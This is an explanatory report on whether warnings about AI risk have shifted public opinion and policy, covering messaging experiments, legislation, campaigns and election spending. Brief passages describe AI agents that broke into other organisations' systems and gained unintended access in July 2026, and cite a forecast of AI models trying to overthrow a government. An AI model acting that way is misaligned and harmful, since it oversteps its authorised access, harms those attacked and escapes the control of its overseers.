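The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a 10-point scale it rose by 0.31, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

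Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that catastrophic headlines distract people from AI's present harms. In the first experiment, the headlines also increased concern about AI's capacity to do immediate harm, by 0.18 on the five-point scale. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after correction, and in the larger third experiment people who had read the headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

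The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this study as proof that the distraction claim is false. That is roughly right for individual readers, although small effects in either direction remain possible. But part of the editors' complaint was about public debate, where newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time for hearings. The experiments did not test how institutions divide their attention.

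The results also don't show how long the effect lasts, since participants answered soon after reading. The quarter-step rise might fade within days, or it might build up as people see similar warnings again. Because participants read headlines, the results also don't show whether Republicans would respond better to a warning from a Republican senator than to one from a scientist.

In an experiment published in 2026, the political scientists Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv did wait some weeks before surveying people, but they studied a different question. They randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to either a human manager or an algorithmic "AI boss", and later asked them about the use of AI in public policy. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), working under the AI boss had little effect on their views, while factual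 information shifted them significantly. This is some evidence that explaining AI can change opinions where experience of it does not. However, an AI boss is much less frightening than the dangers the open letters describe.

### Extinction, or harms closer to home?

Advocates disagree about which danger to put first. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to press for AI regulation, would lead with the threats to jobs and children. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with a danger unlike any they have experienced. They also point out that years of prominent extinction warnings have not produced a mass movement. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

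The lack of a mass movement is only weak evidence that extinction warnings don't work. Nobody knows how much concern there would have been without them, and the Center for AI Safety meant its statement to make severe risks easier to discuss, not to start a mass movement. The 1983 film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, also suggests that catastrophe can hold the public's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers could draw on memories of Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. If that is why the film held their attention, extinction warnings may become more effective as AI systems do visible damage.

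Their direct evidence comes from a test on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed each person four at a time, asking which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, though they ranked fourth of the six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message could persuade people who see it alone. Each theme also had only three messages, so one could shift the average considerably. A single line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have scored around zero, in the middle of the range. Participants only chose between sentences, though the researchers present the test as a guide to what would make people sign a petition or contact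 a representative.

A randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action by testing how 11 arguments affected 3,467 participants' willingness to act. Environmental damage had the largest effect, job losses a much smaller one, and extinction the smallest. Willingness to act was more closely associated with anger than with fear. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, which reports these results, urges donors to fund campaigns against data centres, the buildings that house AI chips. The trial randomised the arguments people read, not their emotions, so it does not prove that making people angry would make them act.

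Extinction came last in both tests, but jobs topped one ranking and did poorly in the other. Trippenbach and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw a threat to those jobs as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

| Evidence | Participants | What it measures | Result for extinction or loss of control |
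|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | 300 Americans per survey | Whether AI comes to mind as a cause of extinction | 7% in 2022, 34% in 2026 |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Concern after reading headlines | Small increase |
| CBS News, September 2026 | 2,051 Americans | Concern and support for a policy | Most worry and want AI slowed; very few want it stopped |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Which message people find most compelling | Last of six themes |
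| Social Change Lab, in ZNetwork | 3,467 people | Willingness to act | Last of 11 arguments |

Both sides can be right about their own evidence, because extinction warnings can make people somewhat more concerned about extinction and still do less than other messages to make them act.

People respond strongly to things they can see and stop, such as data centres. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one near them, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed. ZNetwork reports that Seattle residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium. But opponents were mostly protecting their water, electricity and surroundings, and companies can still build in other cities.

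The same problem affects a campaign about jobs. Dreksler and colleagues cite a study of 24 countries by Busemeyer and Tober, in which people worried about automation were more likely to support compensation for those who lose work. Compensation would help those workers without slowing frontier AI. But CBS News found that concern about jobs was especially high among people who want the government to restrict AI, so the fear may carry over into support for limits.

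The Existential Risk Observatory reports a similar link for extinction. In its earlier studies, people who named AI as a possible cause often supported a government-imposed pause. Both links could arise because people who already distrust AI are more likely to believe the worst of it and to want it restricted. To find out which message builds support for a pause, researchers would have to assign the messages to people at random, ask whether they support a specific pause, and ask again some weeks later.

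## Have warnings about AI changed what policymakers do?

Officials can respond to a warning with easy steps, such as holding a summit or promising a law for later. Passing a rule that companies must obey is harder, and even that may not reduce the danger. Since 2023 governments have given AI risk plenty of attention, collected many promises and passed a few binding rules. It is hard to say how much of this the warnings caused, because new products, accidents and company lobbying also influenced officials at the time.

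### What gets an official's attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, describe an experiment on American state legislators. In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices, choosing at random which message each one received. Some messages told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, an innocent man arrested because of faulty facial recognition. Others gave facts about AI, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Offices that received facts engaged 28% more than the control group, and those that received stories engaged 34% more. Messages about ethics drew as much engagement as messages about economic competition.

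Engagement meant clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar. The percentages are relative to the control group, so if few offices in that group clicked, the increase is a small number of legislators. Schiff and Schiff (2024) later reported in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to respond, but so were those in well-staffed legislatures, who arguably needed the information least. The experiment shows that an outside group can get some attention with an email, but it did not measure what legislators did afterwards, and none of the messages was about extinction.

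Officials may also pick up on what people are already discussing. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. When public messages rose by one standard deviation, Congress posted about 22% more than its weekly average of fewer than seven messages, or one or two extra. Congress had far less effect on the public. For messages about AI's ethical and social effects, the estimated increase in Congress's posts was 13%, but it was not statistically significant, so there may have been no effect.

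Schiff cautions that these figures don't prove cause, since the same event could prompt both groups to write. People who use the hashtag "#AI" are also not representative of the public. These users probably didn't make Congress talk about ethics. Over the three years, ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI messages to about half, while its share of the public's messages rose only slightly, to about 8%.

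Officials' opinions shifted quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022, and about as many in May and June 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, with the larger jump among Republicans, from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect through 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

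The pause letter came out before the second survey, and the extinction statement came out during it. But by then so many people had used ChatGPT or read about it that the survey can't separate the warnings' effect from ChatGPT's. The officials also had little power over frontier AI. Most thought they were unlikely to make any decision about AI in the next few years, and about half felt too poorly informed to make one.

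### What governments did with public comments

Some governments have asked the public what they should do about AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations held in 2023 and 2024. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Colombia's science ministry took comments for just over a week and published its final plan six days later. The American consultation included 52 detailed sub-questions about "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run.

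The researchers looked for evidence that governments had used the input they received, and found one clear case. In response to submissions that asked for specialised oversight, Australia set up a temporary expert group to help design safety rules, which worked until September 2024. Colombia's ministry told the researchers that it had added public contributions, but its final plan kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. American officials said they had listened to concerns, but did not say which ones had made a difference.

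This evidence can't prove the claim in the paper's subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening", because the researchers could detect influence only where a government had recorded it. In July 2024 the American agency recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them for the time being. Many of the anonymous commenters had argued for openness and got roughly what they wanted, though the agency might have reached the same view without them.

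It is also unclear how well the comments represented the public. GW's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025), a university summary of the research, says that most came from academics, firms and policy insiders. That is consistent with the Colombian comments, but individuals sent about 74% of the American ones. Some of these individuals wanted fewer restrictions on AI, so a government that listened more closely would not necessarily have become more cautious.

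### From the 2023 letters to Bletchley

In March 2023, the month of the pause letter, the British government published a plan for AI that proposed no new law or regulator. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. Six days later the extinction statement came out, signed by all three company heads. In early June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

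The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In a speech the week before, Sunak had quoted the extinction statement and announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new models. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate, because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand.

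Officials seldom quote a public warning when they explain a decision, so Sunak's speech is good evidence that the statement influenced him. But he also wanted Britain to lead the world in AI, and the government had already announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April. The company heads had spoken to him in private before they warned the public, and their signatures may have made the statement more persuasive to him than a letter signed only by outsiders.

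President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023. On 30 October he signed an executive order that required developers of the largest new models to report their safety tests to the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that a Mission: Impossible film about a rogue AI had added to the president's worries. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

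The European Union went further, but it had started earlier. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and by December 2022 member states had agreed that it should cover general-purpose systems. In April 2023 a group of members of the European Parliament working on the act answered the pause letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but accepted its core message and called for a global summit. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, read out the extinction statement in her annual address to the Parliament.

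Two months later, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for developers of general-purpose models with self-regulation. European AI start-ups had lobbied against those duties. The final act kept them, and since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Commission was due to gain the power to fine these developers in August 2026. The warnings may have helped the duties survive the negotiations, but the European Union would have had an AI law even without the warnings.

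### Briefing British parliamentarians

In late 2024 ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, began asking British parliamentarians for meetings. By May 2025 it had briefed more than 70 members of both houses and the devolved legislatures, and its staff found that few knew much about AI. ControlAI asked each one to support a public statement that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security and that Britain should deliver the binding regulation it had promised. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

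The government's promise predated the campaign. Labour's 2024 election manifesto offered binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the promise that July. At the end of 2025 ministers had still not published a bill. In the meantime they had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and courted investment from American AI companies.

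ControlAI therefore probably changed what individual parliamentarians said in public. Some might have signed anyway, since those who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. But most signatories did not control the government's timetable, and ministers, who did, had economic reasons to wait.

### California's veto and the state laws that followed

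The link between warnings and legislation is easiest to see in California. In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, and Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California.

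The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill regulated models by their size, although a smaller model might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Many of the bill's supporters blamed the veto on company lobbying. Newsom could have believed his stated reason and also wanted to avoid a fight with one of the state's most important industries.

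Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It dropped the vetoed bill's compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

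In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law and signed it in December. She said the states were acting because the federal government lagged behind. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy.

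Colorado also retreated from the broad AI law it passed in 2024. xAI and the US Justice Department both went to court over the law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the governor signed a replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

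Officials in these three states kept the idea of a law but weakened its requirements. The companies had the most to lose from the provisions that were removed, as one would expect if lobbying worked, although some of those provisions may also have been badly designed. The remaining provisions in California and New York mainly require disclosure, which is still more than many states have. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that a Republican legislator in Utah withdrew a bill on safety plans and incident reports in 2026 and intends to try again. He said states had stepped in because Congress had not acted.

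### Washington before and after the July incidents

Trump spent much of his first two years back in office trying to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the framework's aims, which included protecting children, keeping electricity costs down and preventing censorship, but did not include preventing loss of control over AI.

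Some members of Congress had already started working on frontier AI legislation. In June, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a federal framework that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

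In July, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computer systems, and Anthropic later disclosed break-ins by its own models. Stronger proposals followed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would place a duty of care on AI companies, though it too would override state laws.

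On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee supervises all three. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test models.

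Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but no court can enforce it. The head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

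Still, a president who had resisted restrictions agreed to outside audits, plausibly because of the incidents. One clause asks companies to make sure that their models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways, as models had done over the summer. The audits also resemble the outside evaluation that Amodei, one of the signatories, had proposed two weeks earlier, but the accord does not specify how much access the auditor will have and sets no limits on the pace of progress. Company leaders helped write the public warnings of 2026 and then agreed in person with the president on how to respond, so their private influence is hard to separate from the influence of the warnings.

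The order of events suggests that the break-ins influenced federal policymakers more than the letters did. Extinction warnings had been public for three years without getting the federal government to consider blocking a model, but within about two months of the break-ins, senators were drafting legislation to grant that power. However, the employees' letter came out in late July, after the OpenAI attack, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the break-ins. The older warnings may also have helped officials understand break-ins by AI agents, which they might otherwise have taken for ordinary computer crime.

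Events do not always produce this reaction. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, a study of the early American agenda on AI, Schiff found that policymakers paid very little attention to incidents that showed social or ethical harm, and more to economic and geopolitical ones. An attack on computer networks is easy to see as a matter of national security. Policy might have changed less if the agents had harmed people in less visible ways.

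The incidents cannot explain everything, because California and New York had passed their laws before July 2026. ChatGPT, state politics and the earlier warnings are more likely explanations for those laws.

### AI money in the midterm elections

Two networks of super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president and the company's investors helped to fund, wants light federal rules. Public First, whose donors include Amodei, wants stricter ones. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it on a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress and lost.

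The winning side lost a major donation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew from a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Sledge calculates that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

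Leading the Future saw 41 of its 48 candidates elected to Congress, with two races still uncalled, and Public First had 10 winners out of 17, including Wiener, who wrote the California bills. These totals are weak evidence of which message voters preferred, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Donors also can't be sure that the candidates they back will support their positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he later supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

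Democrats took both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures against data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills. In Gallup's October poll, voters put other issues first. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms.

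Legislators' beliefs about the election result may matter more than its causes. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" and that other members of Congress read it as a mandate. The exit poll was a cruder signal than the district polls in the New Mexico experiment, but it reached every member of Congress at once.

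### What Congress did next

After the election, Trahan made her bill with Obernolte, by then called the FRONTIER Act, stricter. The earlier text would have barred states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Her November revision would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. It would also require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, but Trahan needed him less because her party was about to control the House. That could explain the revision even if the election had little to do with AI.

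In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties also formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the members plan to find out why and inform Congress. Their focus on incidents again suggests that the summer's events shaped what legislators worry about.

As of 4 December Congress had not agreed on a bill. The Associated Press reports that lawmakers were discussing federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their systems, but disagreed about whether to override state laws and whether to create a new committee. Senator Sanders told the Senate that AI should count as a national emergency. That week a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. It modelled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement and budgeted at least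 a million dollars for it.

Any federal law on AI would have to clear several stages. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Opponents need to block a bill at only one stage, which helps explain why a company can gain more from a few friendly senators than campaigners gain from a national majority.

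American officials can act quickly when they see a conventional security threat. In late October newspapers reported that Nvidia's chief executive had a close relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. By the end of November, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese developers' remote access to advanced chips and added seven companies to its trade blacklist. These rules are binding and affect frontier AI, but officials adopted them to keep chips from China, so campaigners for a pause can't claim them as a response to their warnings.

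### Has any of this made AI safer?

A binding rule can be in force for months without anyone knowing whether it works. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the break-ins happened that summer. The law requires companies to publish plans and report incidents, which did not guarantee that break-ins would be prevented, and nobody can tell whether there would have been more without it. The White House accord is even newer, and the companies had not yet agreed on the standards their auditors would apply.

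The best evidence that danger has fallen comes from the testing institutes that Britain and the United States set up around the time of the Bletchley summit. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the American institute had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which an attacker could have combined to take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the company made changes in response.

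These repairs removed weaknesses that a hostile person could have exploited. They also connect the warnings of 2023, through Sunak's speech and a new public body, to safeguards that became measurably harder to attack. But OpenAI had invited the testers, and no law required it to act on their findings. Finding a weakness in a safeguard is also easier than finding out whether a model would pursue aims of its own, the danger that most concerned the people who signed the letters.

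## Is it worth warning policymakers when the effect is uncertain?

Someone who warns a legislator about AI will probably never find out whether it made a difference. Many advocates think the warning is worth giving anyway, because so much is at stake that even a small chance of influence is valuable. This argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

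### What the argument assumes

The argument for warning policymakers is based on the size of the possible loss, since an AI catastrophe could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humans. Speaking up takes little effort by comparison, and officials cannot act on a danger they have never heard of. Even a small chance that a warning leads to a useful precaution would therefore justify the effort.

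80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* adds that politicians fear being blamed for a disaster, especially one they were warned about. If so, a warning could influence even officials who don't believe it. But the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief and not for spending on preparation, although each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Fear of blame also can't motivate politicians to prevent a disaster that would leave no voters alive.

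The argument also holds only if officials learn something new from the warning. By late 2026 this was doubtful in Washington. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who cited the warnings of AI engineers and scientists when she called for an urgent pause. It was more plausible, at least at first, that British parliamentarians would learn something new, since few of those ControlAI briefed knew much about AI.

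Finally, the measures officials adopt must make people safer on average. High stakes are not evidence that they will, because higher stakes increase the harm from a bad rule as much as the benefit from a good one.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign has a 2% chance of producing a good rule that lowers the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, and a 1% chance of producing a bad rule that raises it by one point. The chance of the good rule lowers the overall risk by 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002, and the chance of the bad rule raises it by 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. On balance, the campaign lowers the risk by 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. With about eight billion people alive, that saves 800,000 lives in expectation.

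If the bad rule would raise the chance of extinction by three percentage points, the possibility of getting that rule adds 0.0003 to the risk, and the campaign as a whole raises the risk by 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The campaign is still twice as likely to produce the good rule as the bad one, but that no longer makes up for the damage the bad one would do.

| Invented case | Good rule (2% chance) | Bad rule (1% chance) | Net effect of the campaign |
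|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Risk falls 1 point | Risk rises 1 point | Risk falls by 1 in 10,000 |
| Both rules 100 times weaker | Risk falls 0.01 points | Risk rises 0.01 points | Risk falls by 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Bad rule twice as harmful | Risk falls 1 point | Risk rises 2 points | None |
| Bad rule three times as harmful | Risk falls 1 point | Risk rises 3 points | Risk rises by 1 in 10,000 |

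The argument can hold even if the assumed effects are much too large. If the campaign cost $10 million, another invented figure, its expected cost per life saved would be $12.50. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria charities save a life for roughly $5,000. The campaign could be about 400 times less effective than in the starting case and still match them.

The case for warning policymakers fails if the campaign does more harm than good. If a campaigner has no idea whether her campaign would help or harm, the possible gains and losses cancel out, however high the stakes are. She would do better to find out which rules help before she asks for any. She can also improve the odds by asking for a specific rule that she has examined, because a general alarm leaves officials to choose the rule.

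### Do warnings attract people to AI?

In a letter he signed in August 1939, Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and hinted that Germany was interested. The physicist Leo Szilard, who drafted much of the letter, feared that Germany would build the bomb first. The letter helped start the research that led to the American bomb, and Germany never came close to building one.

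Early AI safety researchers had a similar worry. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they worked as quietly as possible because public attention might start a race to build superintelligence. The article says this fear was not paranoid in hindsight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the danger in his 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

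OpenAI's founders took the danger seriously and decided to build AI themselves. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to him that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and several others launched OpenAI that December. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, also had links to people who warned about AI. Its founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky was one of the first to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone.

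*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) argues that talk of extinction benefits AI companies by making their work sound important, which helps them recruit, and by supporting the view that AI will be extremely powerful, which encourages investment. Well-meaning academics and charities can therefore end up promoting the companies' interests.

These cases show that a warning can speed up the thing it warns about, but not by how much. Neural networks began to beat other methods at recognising images in 2012, and large companies would have invested in them whether or not Bostrom had written a book. Another warning in 2026 would also do less to speed up AI than one did in 2014, because investors can now judge AI's power from its products and sales.

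Governments are a more serious concern, because an official who becomes convinced that superintelligence is possible may want her country to have it first. A warning that only stresses AI's power gives officials a reason to race. Campaigners can reduce this risk by proposing an agreement that would also bind rival countries.

### Can a warning survive party politics?

A reader of a Transformer article commented that a purely left-wing movement would not move a right-wing administration, and that some of the tactics it recommended could make AI safety a partisan issue. Experiments give this worry some support. The political scientist Stephen Nicholson found in 2012 that Americans turned against a policy when they learnt that the other party's leader supported it. Support from their own party's leader did little to persuade them.

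garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that this isn't how it works for issues as popular as regulating AI companies has become. When a politician takes up a popular cause, the politician looks better and the cause looks no worse. President Trump backed down on tariffs and on what garrison calls the occupation of Minneapolis, both under intense partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders opposed Flock cameras, which record passing cars, many right-wingers said that they disliked him but agreed.

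These examples are suggestive, but garrison picked them to make the point, and other pressures were at work in at least one. Trump suspended many of his tariffs in April 2025 after a sharp fall in the markets, so he may have been responding to investors rather than Democrats. If so, a pause looks less likely, since garrison expects it to be exceedingly difficult to get Trump to do something he thinks will hurt the stock market.

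Many Republicans already think AI is developing too fast, and a campaign that lost them would find it much harder to get a law through the Senate or past a veto. Garrison recommends funding groups on the right as well as the left, which would limit the damage if the theory about popular issues is wrong.

Individual experts can keep their audience more easily by not airing unrelated political opinions in public. *You're an AI expert, not an influencer* recommends this because people came to hear about AI and may find the politics awkward.

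### What if the predicted disaster doesn't happen?

Some of the warnings in 2026 included timeframes. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave three public lectures that autumn. 80,000 Hours, in its introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, summarises his view that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

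If 2027 passes without major incident, sceptics will remember these dates. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (p(doom) is the probability someone gives to an AI disaster) already compares AI warnings with apocalyptic claims from the environmental movement. The best-known of those claims, which critics of environmentalism still quote, is Paul Ehrlich's prediction in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed many people, but far fewer than he predicted, partly because farmers adopted more productive crops.

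Tornado warnings provide better evidence because they are common enough to study statistically. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by between 12% and 29%. People there had probably learnt to take warnings less seriously. But they had many warnings to learn from, whereas a legislator has had only a few about AI and often can't tell whether those were wrong.

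Christiano described a risk, so a year without a coup would not refute him. A disaster with a 10% chance of happening won't happen nine times out of ten. A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might have failed at the start of 2000. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs were necessary.

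Predicting when a danger will arrive can be useful, because officials tend to put off problems that have no date attached. But if the date proves wrong, a campaigner can lose her credibility even if she was right about the danger. She is safer saying what she has observed, such as the break-ins by AI agents, and what further evidence would make her more or less worried.

### Poor rules and protected companies

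Public alarm sometimes leads to a precaution that backfires. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, large crowds in Germany protested against nuclear power, and the government began to close the country's reactors. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. They estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by the extra air pollution. Unless the reactors were much more dangerous than experts believed, closing them left people less safe.

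Frightened officials could make a similar mistake with AI if they have no good proposal in front of them. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents writers and programmers suing AI companies over copyright, complains in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that predictions drawn from science fiction mostly express fear and do not lead to realistic policy. He does not deny the danger, and thinks a disaster from failed alignment is much more likely than one from an AI with malicious intentions.

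Rules can also protect companies that are already ahead. When the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and economists found that the supplier market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the change had faded by the end of that year, but it persisted in advertising, where Google and Facebook were strong.

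Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, suspects AI companies of wanting this outcome. Duncan, a software engineer, worries more about cheap hacking with AI than about a rogue superintelligence, and thinks a handful of companies are using the fear of superintelligence to lock everyone else out of the technology. Breakthrough Journal reports another suspicion, that industry leaders want to slow down because they have spent heavily on a race that nobody can win.

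We can't judge whether the danger is real from a company's motive, although the motive is a good reason to check the company's proposals carefully. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed California's 2024 bill, even though its cost threshold would have spared most small competitors. This is evidence against the idea that the companies want strict rules. They may still welcome milder rules that they can easily afford. Rules against releasing powerful models for anyone to download would favour the leading companies most, even if officials adopted them purely for safety.

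### Do bold demands help moderate ones?

Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, while Amodei asks for a slower pace. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's more extreme members on its moderates the "radical flank effect." The radicals might discredit everyone who shares their cause or make the moderates look reasonable.

Herbert Haines, who introduced the term in the 1980s, studied donations to American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Moderate groups received much more money as other parts of the movement became more militant, which suggests that the militants helped them. More recent research on climate protest also suggests that radical groups can help moderate ones. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway around London for several days. People who became more aware of the group afterwards also became more supportive of Friends of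 the Earth, a moderate organisation.

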